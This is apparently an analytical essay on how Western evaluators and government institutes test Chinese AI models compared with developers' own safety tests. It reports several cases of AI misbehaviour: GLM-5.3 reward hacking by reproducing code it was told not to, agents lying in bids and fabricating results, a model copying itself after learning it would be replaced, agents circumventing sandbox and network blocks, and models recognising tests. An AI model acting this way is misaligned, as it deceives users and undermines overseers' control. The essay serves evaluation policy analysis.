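Irregular, an AI security firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, the model used its access to one application to reach internal services, then coordinated work across several machines, writing and repairing its own scripts.

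Irregular had first seen this kind of performance in GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, according to The Straits Times. The scenarios were not identical, so comparing nine out of ten with three out of 13 gives only a rough idea of the gap.

Irregular also tested how well GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the firm had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory. A model can use the original to spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, without understanding why the new code is dangerous. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this. Irregular had seen American models do the same, so the problem affects vulnerability tests of models from both countries. It does not undermine the attack scenarios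 in the same way, since those required the model to work through a network.

When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. Help Net Security reports that the researchers called this reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by breaking a rule the task depends on. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have recorded these runs as successes. For a company that gives an agent access to its systems, the broken instruction may matter more than the correct answer. Irregular advised companies to test how reliably a model obeys restrictions before giving it more freedom.

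GLM-5.3 is not an isolated case. By September 2026, Reuters had found at least 20 studies documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, according to a report carried by The Straits Times. None of the studies contained evidence that such an agent had escaped its operator's control on its own, which agents at American companies had done that year.

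## How the coverage differs from what Western developers test on their own models

Western evaluators have published many tests of Chinese models, but only their cyber tests come close to what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run on their own models. These developers test whether their new models could help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or do the work of AI researchers. They also test for misalignment, which means that a model pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. GLM-5.3 showed a small case of misalignment when it wrote out code from memory after Irregular had told it not to.

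### The developers' own tests

Each of the three companies has a written policy that links test results to what the company must do next. METR, an American research organisation that measures how well AI models work alone, compared policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that most set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and require strong new protections. The 12 companies it listed in August 2025 included Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese developer. DeepSeek published its risk policy more than a year later.

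The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" level if it could open new ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and discusses models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic also tests for hacking ability and misalignment, and publishes the results in its system cards, the reports that developers release with new models.

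Automated AI research is the least familiar of these domains. The worry is that a model able to do a researcher's job could speed up the development of stronger models so much that nobody has time to make them safe. A developer might test for this by asking the model to make slow training code run faster, then comparing the result with what a human engineer achieves in the same number of hours.

System cards also report tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection, the developers' usual name for the technique behind agent hijacking. Western developers therefore test for the weaknesses that Cisco and CAISI found in DeepSeek's models, but they weigh and use the results differently. If OpenAI finds that a model could seriously help someone make a pathogen, it relies on the model's refusals and filters to keep the public from getting that help, so a jailbreak that defeats them is a reason to delay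 the release. The same jailbreak matters much less in a model that knows too little to be dangerous. Cisco reported that it could jailbreak R1 on every request, but it did not measure how much R1 knew.

METR also found that seven of the policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, covered elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Without elicitation, a developer could underestimate a dangerous model and release it with weak protections.

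### The institutes' tests of American models

Government institutes have also tested American models, so the same evaluator's choices can be compared across countries. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, cyber, and software and AI development, and the Claude test also covered the strength of the model's safeguards. Neither test included political narratives.

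The American institute found that public jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. It published this about two months before Cisco jailbroke R1, and the finding drew far less attention than Cisco's.

UK AISI later began testing for misalignment too. It placed four frontier models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, in the role of coding assistants at an AI company to check whether they would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed cases.

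The institutes' newer public results on American models mostly cover cyber, because GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview served as comparisons in the reports on Chinese models. Government testers also examined GPT-5.5's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that such testing achieves little if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe to release and the company is not obliged to listen to them. The article concedes that OpenAI's updated safeguards might well withstand jailbreaks, but says the public has to take the company's word for it.

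The table below compares published tests. The institutes do some work in private, so a blank in the table means only that no prominent test is public.

| Domain | Developers on their own models | US and UK institutes on American models | Western evaluators on Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Capability, uplift and refusals | Biological capability (2024) | Mostly refusals; capability in OpenAI's 2025 comparison |
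| Cyberattack | Capability and refusals | Capability (2024 and 2026) | Capability (2025 and 2026), refusals |
| Automated AI research | Capability | Software and AI development (2024) | Software engineering; long tasks done alone |
| Misalignment | Deception, sabotage, evading oversight | Sabotage of safety research (UK AISI) | A few tests by private firms |
| Jailbreaks | Yes, to check the safeguards | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), GPT-5.5 (2026) | Yes, since January 2025 |
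| Agent hijacking | Yes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (January 2025), public contest on 13 models | DeepSeek (2025), GLM-5.2 (2026) |
| Data security | Outside the frameworks | No | Audits of DeepSeek's app, website and servers |
| Political claims | Balance between American parties, outside the frameworks | Only as a baseline for Chinese models | Agreement with CCP talking points |

### The same evaluator, different domains

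The institutes treat the two countries' models most alike in cyber testing. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 and the leading American models the same exploits to build and the same simulated network to attack. CAISI also places both countries' models on a single scale of cyber ability going back to early 2025. According to The Decoder, both trends rise, and the Chinese trend has stayed below the American one throughout.

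In 2024 the institutes measured what Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 could do in biology. In 2026 CAISI measured how readily GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biology questions, but not whether it knew the answers. The public therefore has no government estimate of how dangerous the model's biological knowledge is. Lack of access cannot be the reason CAISI didn't test this, because it had the model's weights.

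CAISI tested DeepSeek and Kimi for censorship, measured as agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and included American models only as a baseline. If the same institute leaves censorship out of its reviews of American models, differences in staff or equipment cannot explain the choice.

Timing weakens this comparison, though. The joint tests date from 2024, and the American institute got its new name and its mandate on "adversary" systems in June 2025. Its tests of Claude and GLM-5.2 may differ partly because the institute changed, which would have affected its tests of American models too. A joint biology test of a 2026 American model, published in the same form as the one for o1, would help separate the effect of that change from the effect of a model's country of origin. The British institute's mandate did not shift towards foreign rivals in this way, and its published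 work on Chinese models has covered only cyber.

### Release decisions and advice to buyers

A developer tests its own model to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with which protections. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos Preview because the model did well on hacking tests.

CAISI has no say over what DeepSeek or Z.ai releases. Its reports are for American agencies and companies deciding whether to use a Chinese model, and for officials who want to know how far ahead American developers are, so they cover prices, general ability and how many months Chinese models lag behind. A developer has no safety reason to calculate its lead over a rival. Developers test their own models against thresholds that trigger precautions inside the company, which are of little use to a buyer.

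Timing limits what outside tests can do. CAISI published its assessments of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in the month after each model's release. Kimi K3 was a partial exception, because NIST published the joint cyber test on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, which Moonshot then released.

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argues that the order matters because nobody can take back an open-weight model. It says DeepSeek's V3.2 is probably too weak to be dangerous, but that some later open-weight model will cross a dangerous threshold, and a developer who skips capability tests will not know when this happens. This is a strong argument for testing before release, and it applies equally to gpt-oss, which OpenAI put through worst-case tests before publishing the weights.

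Some Chinese developers have started to use capability results in the same way. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and DeepSeek's policy requires tests without guardrails for some of its open-weight releases. Testing by outsiders can still be useful, since a developer has an incentive to find its own model safe. But outsiders get their results too late to change a release unless the developer gives them early access.

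### Uplift, AI research and political claims

Western developers have run uplift trials on their own models. For Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic asked participants to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model's help, and specialists compared the plans. This kind of trial doesn't show whether anyone could carry out the plans, but it measures the risk more directly than a count of refusals does. No Western evaluator covered here has published an uplift trial of a Chinese model.

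Automated AI research has had almost as little public testing. CAISI's software benchmarks test whether Chinese models can repair bugs and rewrite programs. AI researchers need these skills, but a model could have both and still be unable to design an experiment. In 2025, METR tested DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models on longer software tasks that the models had to finish alone. Those models are now old, and neither CAISI nor METR has published a test of whether a current Chinese model could do an AI researcher's work.

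None of the three American frameworks includes Chinese Communist Party narratives as a risk domain. The closest domain is harmful manipulation in Google DeepMind's framework, which covers a model's ability to change what people believe and do. That ability is separate from favouring a government, since a model that recites official slogans may not persuade anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models for political bias, but they treat it as a matter of product quality, and neither makes release depend on the score.

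Chinese evaluators give politics more weight. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, compared Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks and found that they use similar methods on different subjects, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Foreign tests tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. Training a model to follow the official line can therefore improve a Chinese developer's results at home and worsen them on CAISI's censorship test.

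The division is not absolute. CAICT also assessed the security of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote a safety assessment of some 20 Chinese and Western models that runs to about 100 pages. The newsletter Import AI noted that the assessment's concerns and findings closely resembled those of Western laboratories. Its subjects included automated AI research and strategic deception, two of the domains that Western evaluators have mostly not tested in Chinese models.

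### Who tests Chinese models for misalignment

In late September 2026, Reuters published a review of deception and rule-breaking by agents that run on Chinese models. The Straits Times carried the review, which drew on more than 200 documents, under the title *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. Chinese universities and laboratories ran most of the studies the review describes in detail.

A team from 360 AI Security Lab, Beihang University, Peking University and the University of Nottingham's Ningbo campus had AI agents compete for customer contracts in a simulation. They told each agent what its product could do and what the customer required, then asked it to bid. Agents on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and agents on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. Agents on American models behaved similarly.

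The researchers then let the agents learn from earlier rounds, and deception by the three Chinese models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. A rate that starts at 84% or 88% cannot rise by 20 points, so the increases must refer to another measure or starting point. The high rates are still worrying for anyone who plans to let agents write bids, a use that Chinese government guidance had listed in May. They are weaker evidence that an agent would try to escape human control, since the agents were exaggerating to win a sale for the people they worked for.

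In a study by the Shanghai laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, 11 agents encountered broken tools and missing files. Agents built on both Chinese and American models guessed at answers, simulated results or fabricated files instead of admitting failure. The researchers distinguished this from hallucination because the agents had information showing that the task had failed. To make this distinction, an evaluator must read the agent's record of its work as well as its final answer.

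In March 2025, Fudan University reported a controlled experiment in which a system running on an Alibaba model came across information that it would be replaced, then copied itself to another computing environment without being told to. The copy did not reach the wider internet.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American non-profit, told Reuters that these were the warning signs American laboratories were seeing, but in less capable systems. He did not think them particularly dangerous yet. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University was more worried and said the ingredients for an uncontrolled escape were present. They agree on what the agents did but disagree on how much people should worry about bad behaviour in an artificial test when the agents are not yet good at it.

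Chinese developers have also published some evidence against their own models. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed their technical papers in his newsletter *AI Under Heaven*. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported that agents inside a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, used network access to look for answers outside it. DeepSeek disclosed the most. After the company denied its model access to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the model found another way to reach it and tried to forge official system instructions. Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox. Alibaba did not measure whether the attempts succeeded, and it sells a competing model.

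Colville found no paper that disclosed an agent breaking through a properly configured sandbox or causing an incident in another organisation's systems. This is limited reassurance, because Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American rules do not guarantee public disclosure either, and the public first heard about the incident involving OpenAI's agents from the victim, Hugging Face. Colville thinks both the developer and the victim would be less likely to disclose a similar incident in China.

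Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, is one of a few private groups outside China that have run tests. It ran a misalignment test designed by Anthropic on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The test puts a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or its continued operation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that the Chinese models went within months from almost never recognising such tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

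Results are hard to interpret when a model can recognize that it is being tested. It may behave well because it has noticed the test, or badly because it is playing along with a scenario it takes to be fiction. The problem is at least as serious for Western developers' own tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% for evaluation awareness, so a good result on this kind of test in an American system card needs the same caution as one for DeepSeek.

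The American company Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in August 2026. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* describes the model as having broken out of a sandbox from UK AISI, though the claim came from Frontier Security, not the British institute. According to Colville's less dramatic account, the firm had configured the sandbox wrongly, so that it allowed access to a list of websites including GitHub, and Kimi K3 went straight there. Using that access shows that a model will look for answers where it should not, but not that it can defeat a secure environment.

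These efforts, like Irregular's work on GLM-5.3, are small and private. UK AISI tested Claude for sabotage, but no comparable test of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai has been published. The institute could run one on open weights without the developers' permission.

### What Chinese developers publish

Outsiders would have less to find out if Chinese developers published more of their own safety test results. SemiAnalysis's count of published safety tests, which Reuters reported in October 2026, covers models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm counted only specific results for a named model, on subjects such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities.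 It excluded general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

Of the 857 releases, 31 met this standard, 13 had some disclosure that fell short of it, and 813 had none. Only nine results were out by launch, so a company choosing a model on the day of its release would have found one for about 1% of releases.

The 3.6% figure doesn't measure how much less often Chinese companies publish safety results than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some major launches, but nobody has calculated what share of all American releases over the same years those reports cover. The nine Chinese companies averaged 95 releases each, probably including many small or specialised versions. An American company might not publish separate safety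 results for such versions either. Counting only each company's most capable models would be fairer and might give a higher Chinese percentage.

Another SemiAnalysis finding, which avoids the problem of small models, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities across cyber, biology and loss of control. Those domains are close to the ones American frameworks treat as most serious. Chinese law does not require such tests. According to SemiAnalysis, Beijing's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and the government's AI Safety Governance Framework describes risks such as deceiving evaluators but imposes no duties that depend on a model's capability. In November, two months after the period SemiAnalysis studied, Concordia AI published a DeepSeek-funded assessment of V4 Pro 0813 that covered all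 three domains.

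## Why evaluators chose these domains

Six things could explain what Western evaluators tested in Chinese models: official instructions, the cost of each test, the products that security firms sell, the needs of the intended readers, the models' abilities, and rivalry with China. More than one may apply. CAISI's choices are the easiest to check against these explanations, because it works under a published instruction and has assessed several Chinese models since September 2025. Outsiders can only infer private evaluators' motives from what those evaluators tested, when they tested it and what they stood to gain.

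### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July, directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results "as appropriate". The instruction comes under the heading of free speech and American values, in a list that also requires NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Trump signed an order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government on the day of the plan's release, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. The censorship test was therefore part of a wider campaign about political bias in AI.

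Under the plan's later section on national security, CAISI should also work with frontier developers to test their systems for cyber risks and for risks from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It should examine adversaries' systems for "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence", including backdoors, and assess what those systems can do, how widely people use them and how the international competition stands.

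The plan also says American models deserve attention first because the United States leads in AI, so the dangers found in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will soon have. The plan doesn't forbid CAISI from testing a Chinese model for biological risks. But an official who followed the text closely would test American models for weapons risks and Chinese ones for vulnerabilities and propaganda, which is largely what happened in 2025.

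### What CAISI published, report by report

The table shows the domains for which CAISI published results in five reports on Chinese models. "No" means only that the report contains no result.

| Domain | September 2025: DeepSeek | December 2025: Kimi K2 Thinking | May 2026: V4 Pro | July 2026: GLM-5.2 | July 2026: Kimi K3, with UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
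| Hacking ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent hijacking | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Refusals and jailbreaks | Yes | No | No | Yes, for cyber and biology | Only during the hacking tests |
| Censorship | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cost | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Adoption | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The Straits Times reported on a sixth assessment, of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities, which followed in September 2026.

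Hacking ability is the only domain in all five columns, so CAISI's interest in cyber risks predates 2026. In 2026 the tests became harder, moving from contest puzzles to working exploits and a simulated company network, and the amount of space the reports gave to cyber also changed. Biology was new in July 2026.

The first two reports fit the Action Plan well. NIST announced the DeepSeek results ten weeks after the plan came out, and its announcement listed CAISI's tasks in nearly the plan's own words: capabilities, adoption, competition, vulnerabilities and foreign influence. The report touched on each of them. Cost is not on the list, though it could come under competition. In December, NIST again reported on capability, censorship and adoption.

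CAISI's reports do not fully match the plan. The plan calls for CAISI to consider backdoors, but none of the five reports describes a search for them. The plan sets no end date for the censorship work, but CAISI published nothing on censorship in V4 Pro or GLM-5.2. CAISI described the scope of its GLM-5.2 report as "capabilities, security, and safeguards" but did not explain why it left out censorship.

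The plan also came too late to explain the earliest private tests, since Cisco, Wiz and Anthropic had all examined DeepSeek by early February 2025, more than five months earlier. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP had already accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and altering its answers to match propaganda, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. Judging by the dates, the plan probably turned concerns already common in Washington into an order to CAISI.

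### The missing censorship results

Several things might explain why the censorship results stopped, but the June 2026 halt to CAISI's publications was not the original cause. Officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. NIST had released the V4 Pro results, which already omitted censorship, on 1 May, a month before Trump signed the order.

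Leadership turmoil at CAISI is another possible explanation. In April 2026, the month CAISI tested V4 Pro, the White House asked CAISI's new director to resign days after he started. His successor left after a few months, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A small organisation without stable leadership might well drop a test that nobody was pressing for, but the only evidence for this explanation is that the dates fit.

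CAISI may also have run the test without publishing the results. The plan's words "as appropriate" allow that, and the Wall Street Journal's sources said CAISI was still evaluating models internally after the order to stop publishing. The table may therefore be missing other domains that CAISI tested.

### Cheap tests and expensive ones

Anyone with the weights, or an account on a hosted service, can send a model harmful requests and count the refusals. An uplift study is much slower and more expensive, and researchers may have to keep its most informative results secret. If cost and access decided what evaluators tested, refusal tests should have come first and from many groups, and biological tests later and from a few well-funded ones.

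The tests roughly followed this pattern. Cisco jailbroke R1 within days and at little cost, while SecureBio's large biology study came in 2026 and still measured refusals rather than uplift. Anthropic's early biology test is an exception, but it supports the explanation because Anthropic already had biology questions written for its own models.

CAISI has reason to economise too. AP puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a relatively cheap kind of biology test, which did not check the answers for accuracy.

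Saving effort cannot explain why the censorship results disappeared, though. CAISI had already written the questions and set up the grading. The DeepSeek test had 190 questions in two languages, so one run produced 380 answers, or less than a million tokens at 2,000 tokens an answer. According to NIST, V4 Pro could use up to a million tokens, by CAISI's weighted count, on each hacking challenge. Running all 285 challenges could therefore use hundreds of times as many tokens as the censorship test. CAISI saved effort by running V4 Pro on only some of those challenges, but dropping the censorship questions would have saved very little.

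NIST acknowledges that access to Kimi K3 was limited, which helps explain why that report includes only a narrow set of hacking tests. The two institutes still chose to use the access they had to test cyber capabilities.

The lack of a public biology capability test is only weak evidence that no agency has run one, because agencies may keep such tests secret. The June 2026 executive order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the cyber capability of advanced models, and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026). A government that classifies its cyber benchmarks is unlikely to publish detailed results from testing a Chinese model on pathogens.

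### Sellers and buyers

Security firms gain customers when they find flaws that their products can fix. Cisco and NowSecure each found the kind of problem in DeepSeek that customers pay them to address. These firms probably did not test R1 for help with bioweapons because an ordinary company has no reason to buy protection against that risk. These explanations are inferences, since firms rarely say they chose a test to win customers.

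Commercial motives explain the firms' choice of domains better than their choice of Chinese models. Most of their Western customers presumably use American models, so the same motives should lead the firms to test those too. Cisco did so in 2026, and some of the American models did poorly. So many firms tested R1 in the same few weeks probably because it had suddenly become famous. A sales motive also doesn't make a finding false, and DeepSeek's database did in fact have no password.

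CAISI sells nothing, but it writes for particular audiences. NIST wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek's shortcomings could endanger "application developers, consumers and U.S. national security". Budd later defended the public reports on similar grounds, arguing that they helped researchers, developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

Companies that use Chinese models describe needs that biology tests would not meet. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told congressional investigators they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. DoorDash said it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats and checks model files with cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether anyone has altered a file. A company with these concerns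 would want to know how easily an agent can be hijacked.

If CAISI wrote mainly for such companies, its reports should cover hijacking, price and data security. The 2025 report covered the first two but left out data security, because CAISI tested the model's weights and not DeepSeek's service. The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 also left out price. It instead gave Z.ai's 2025 revenue ($105 million) and its stock market value, which had risen from $7 billion to about $65 billion in six months. Those figures are more useful to someone following Chinese industry than to someone choosing a model.

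The audience for CAISI's reports may have shifted in June. Trump's executive order gave the new cyber benchmarks to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the reports that followed in July were mostly about hacking. But the GLM-5.2 report had a full section on hijacking, which matters to any company with an AI agent, so CAISI was still writing for businesses.

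### How capable the models were

On one view, evaluators had no need to look for weapons risks in Chinese models until those models became good enough to pose them, because a model that knows less than its rivals adds little to what an attacker can already do. Tim Fist made a version of this argument in 2025 testimony to the House science committee. He warned that developers could give models backdoors that nobody has a good way of detecting, or modify models to spread an ideology. But he thought these risks were "likely not an acute threat to national security" while people used Chinese models only as chatbots.

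The broad timing supports this explanation. UK AISI found that open-weight models came closer to the best closed models in cyber capability between 2025 and mid-2026. CAISI's exploit tests and biology questions appeared in the same period. In August, according to Axios, Z.ai itself treated GLM-5.3's hacking ability as a reason to delay releasing the model's weights.

The explanation fits individual reports less well. In May 2026, V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, yet NIST published no tests of its refusals in cyber or biology. Eleven weeks later, NIST published both for GLM-5.2, although CAISI had scored the two models almost equally on science.

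| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | about 32% | 39.3% |

A one-point difference in science is well within the margin of error, so GLM-5.2's knowledge cannot be the reason CAISI added biology questions. CAISI might have added the extra cyber tests partly because the model scored better on hacking.

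Advances in American models may have mattered more. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the Wall Street Journal reported that models capable of carrying out cyberattacks disrupted the administration's hands-off approach to AI. If Chinese models will later develop the same capabilities as American ones, as the Action Plan assumes, officials who had just seen Mythos Preview had good reason to check how soon an open-weight model would match it. This explanation fits the timing of the July reports better than any change in the Chinese models between May and July, but no official has given it as the reason.

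A model's lag behind the frontier is also an imperfect reason not to test it. An attacker whom Anthropic would block gains more from a slightly weaker model that he can download and modify than from a stronger one he can't use. Evaluators who waited for Chinese models to catch up would therefore have started too late. Anthropic and OpenAI each ran biology tests on Chinese models in 2025 instead of waiting.

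### Rivalry with China

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the 2025 report as a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". He said DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". If rivalry had determined the choice of domains, CAISI would probably have favoured tests that American models win and not reported the ones they lose.

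All five reports compare Chinese models with American ones, and those from 2026 chart the gap between the two countries. CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between July and September 2026, although officials had told it to stop publishing assessments. AP reported in November that the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why reports on some systems' safety had ceased. The administration seems to have been more willing to release findings about Chinese models than about American ones, although nobody has confirmed such a policy.

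Other results suggest that rivalry alone does not explain the choice of domains. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on most benchmarks, and that no public attack had hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also dropped its censorship tests, which an institute choosing tests for propaganda would have kept, because censorship is the domain where an American win is most certain.

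It is also hard to tell whether rivalry or the mandate explains the choice of domains, because the Action Plan describes Chinese models as "adversary" systems and calls for CAISI to report on the competition. An official who only followed instructions would have produced much the same 2025 report as one who wanted American companies to win.

CAISI's mandate best explains its choices in 2025, because it accounts for censorship and adoption, which few evaluators concerned mainly with safety would have included alongside hacking tests. Capability explains the heavier cyber tests of 2026 better than the mandate does, and probably the biology questions too, provided that it includes the capability of the American models that came first. None of the six explanations accounts well for why the censorship results stopped.

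### Arguments over the 2025 report

Hartford made the fullest case against the DeepSeek report. He complained about missing comparisons and private benchmarks, but his more basic objection was that the government had presented ordinary findings as a danger to the nation. In his view, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak than heavily protected American ones, sometimes repeated Chinese government views, did slightly worse on some benchmarks and allegedly cost more, none of which involves malicious behaviour. He accepted that a government may promote its own industries, but asked it to "call it what it is".

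He also asked how Americans would have reacted if China had published such a report about Meta's Llama. The comparison is a good one because Cisco had jailbroken Llama almost as often as R1, so a Chinese ministry could have written a very similar press release using an American company's data.

Hartford's criticism applies better to the press release than to the tests. He accused NIST of confusing DeepSeek's app with the downloaded weights. Lutnick's warning about "foreign AI" did blur the two, but CAISI tested only the weights. Hartford also objected that NIST gave no method for its claim about cost per token, but TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that CAISI compared the cost of finishing whole tasks, including retries. CAISI was also more cautious than Lutnick. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*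 quotes CAISI's statements that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that the report does not assert any model's superiority.

The report's defenders were more interested in how its findings combine. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, told Axios that Chinese models were easier to subvert, more likely to push Party narratives and "spreading fast". He called this "Huawei on steroids". An easily hijacked model can do more harm when it is widely used, and V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, about 25% more than the American open-weight model in CAISI's comparison received in its first month. On this argument, CAISI was right to report adoption together with security, and Hartford should not have judged each finding separately.

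The comparison with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is partly right. The House Homeland Security Committee recalls that Congress heard warnings about Huawei's equipment in 2012 and later paid for a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. AI models could be even harder to remove, because companies adapt and rename them, and a product's users may never learn which model it contains. But a maker of network equipment can send updates to machines already in use, whereas DeepSeek cannot change weights on someone else's server. The comparison therefore supports keeping track of where Chinese models run more than it supports fears that Beijing could control them remotely.

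### Risks named in the 2026 advisory and House report

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI warned about distillation, which no CAISI test had measured. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of training their models on billions of tokens taken from American models. According to the agencies, the companies hid their identity behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

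The advisory mostly concerns lost technological leadership. It advises American AI companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence with one another and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. The agencies also warn that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities for use against the United States and its allies, according to ANI's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*.

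In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out, so GPT-5's answers could have helped only with later versions. This doesn't refute the general accusation, but the public list is too imprecise to show which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

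When two House committees opened their investigation in April, John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, said Chinese models were "trained by China's censorship regime" and contained hidden vulnerabilities that put Americans' data at risk (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). By the time the committees published their joint report on 20 November, the emphasis had moved to dependence on cheap Chinese models, the copying of American ones, and models with hacking ability that anyone can download. Neither censorship nor biological weapons appears in the headings of the report's five findings.

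The table compares the main risks in the two documents with what CAISI had published.

| Risk | Who named it | CAISI's published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Agencies and committees | Hacking ability, in every report |
| Copying of American models | Agencies and committees | None |
| Military use | Agencies | None |
| Economic dependence | Committees | Adoption figures in 2025, none in the 2026 reports above |
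| Safeguards that users can strip out | Committees | Acknowledged for GLM-5.2, but not tested |
| Behaviour that ordinary tests may miss | Committees | None |

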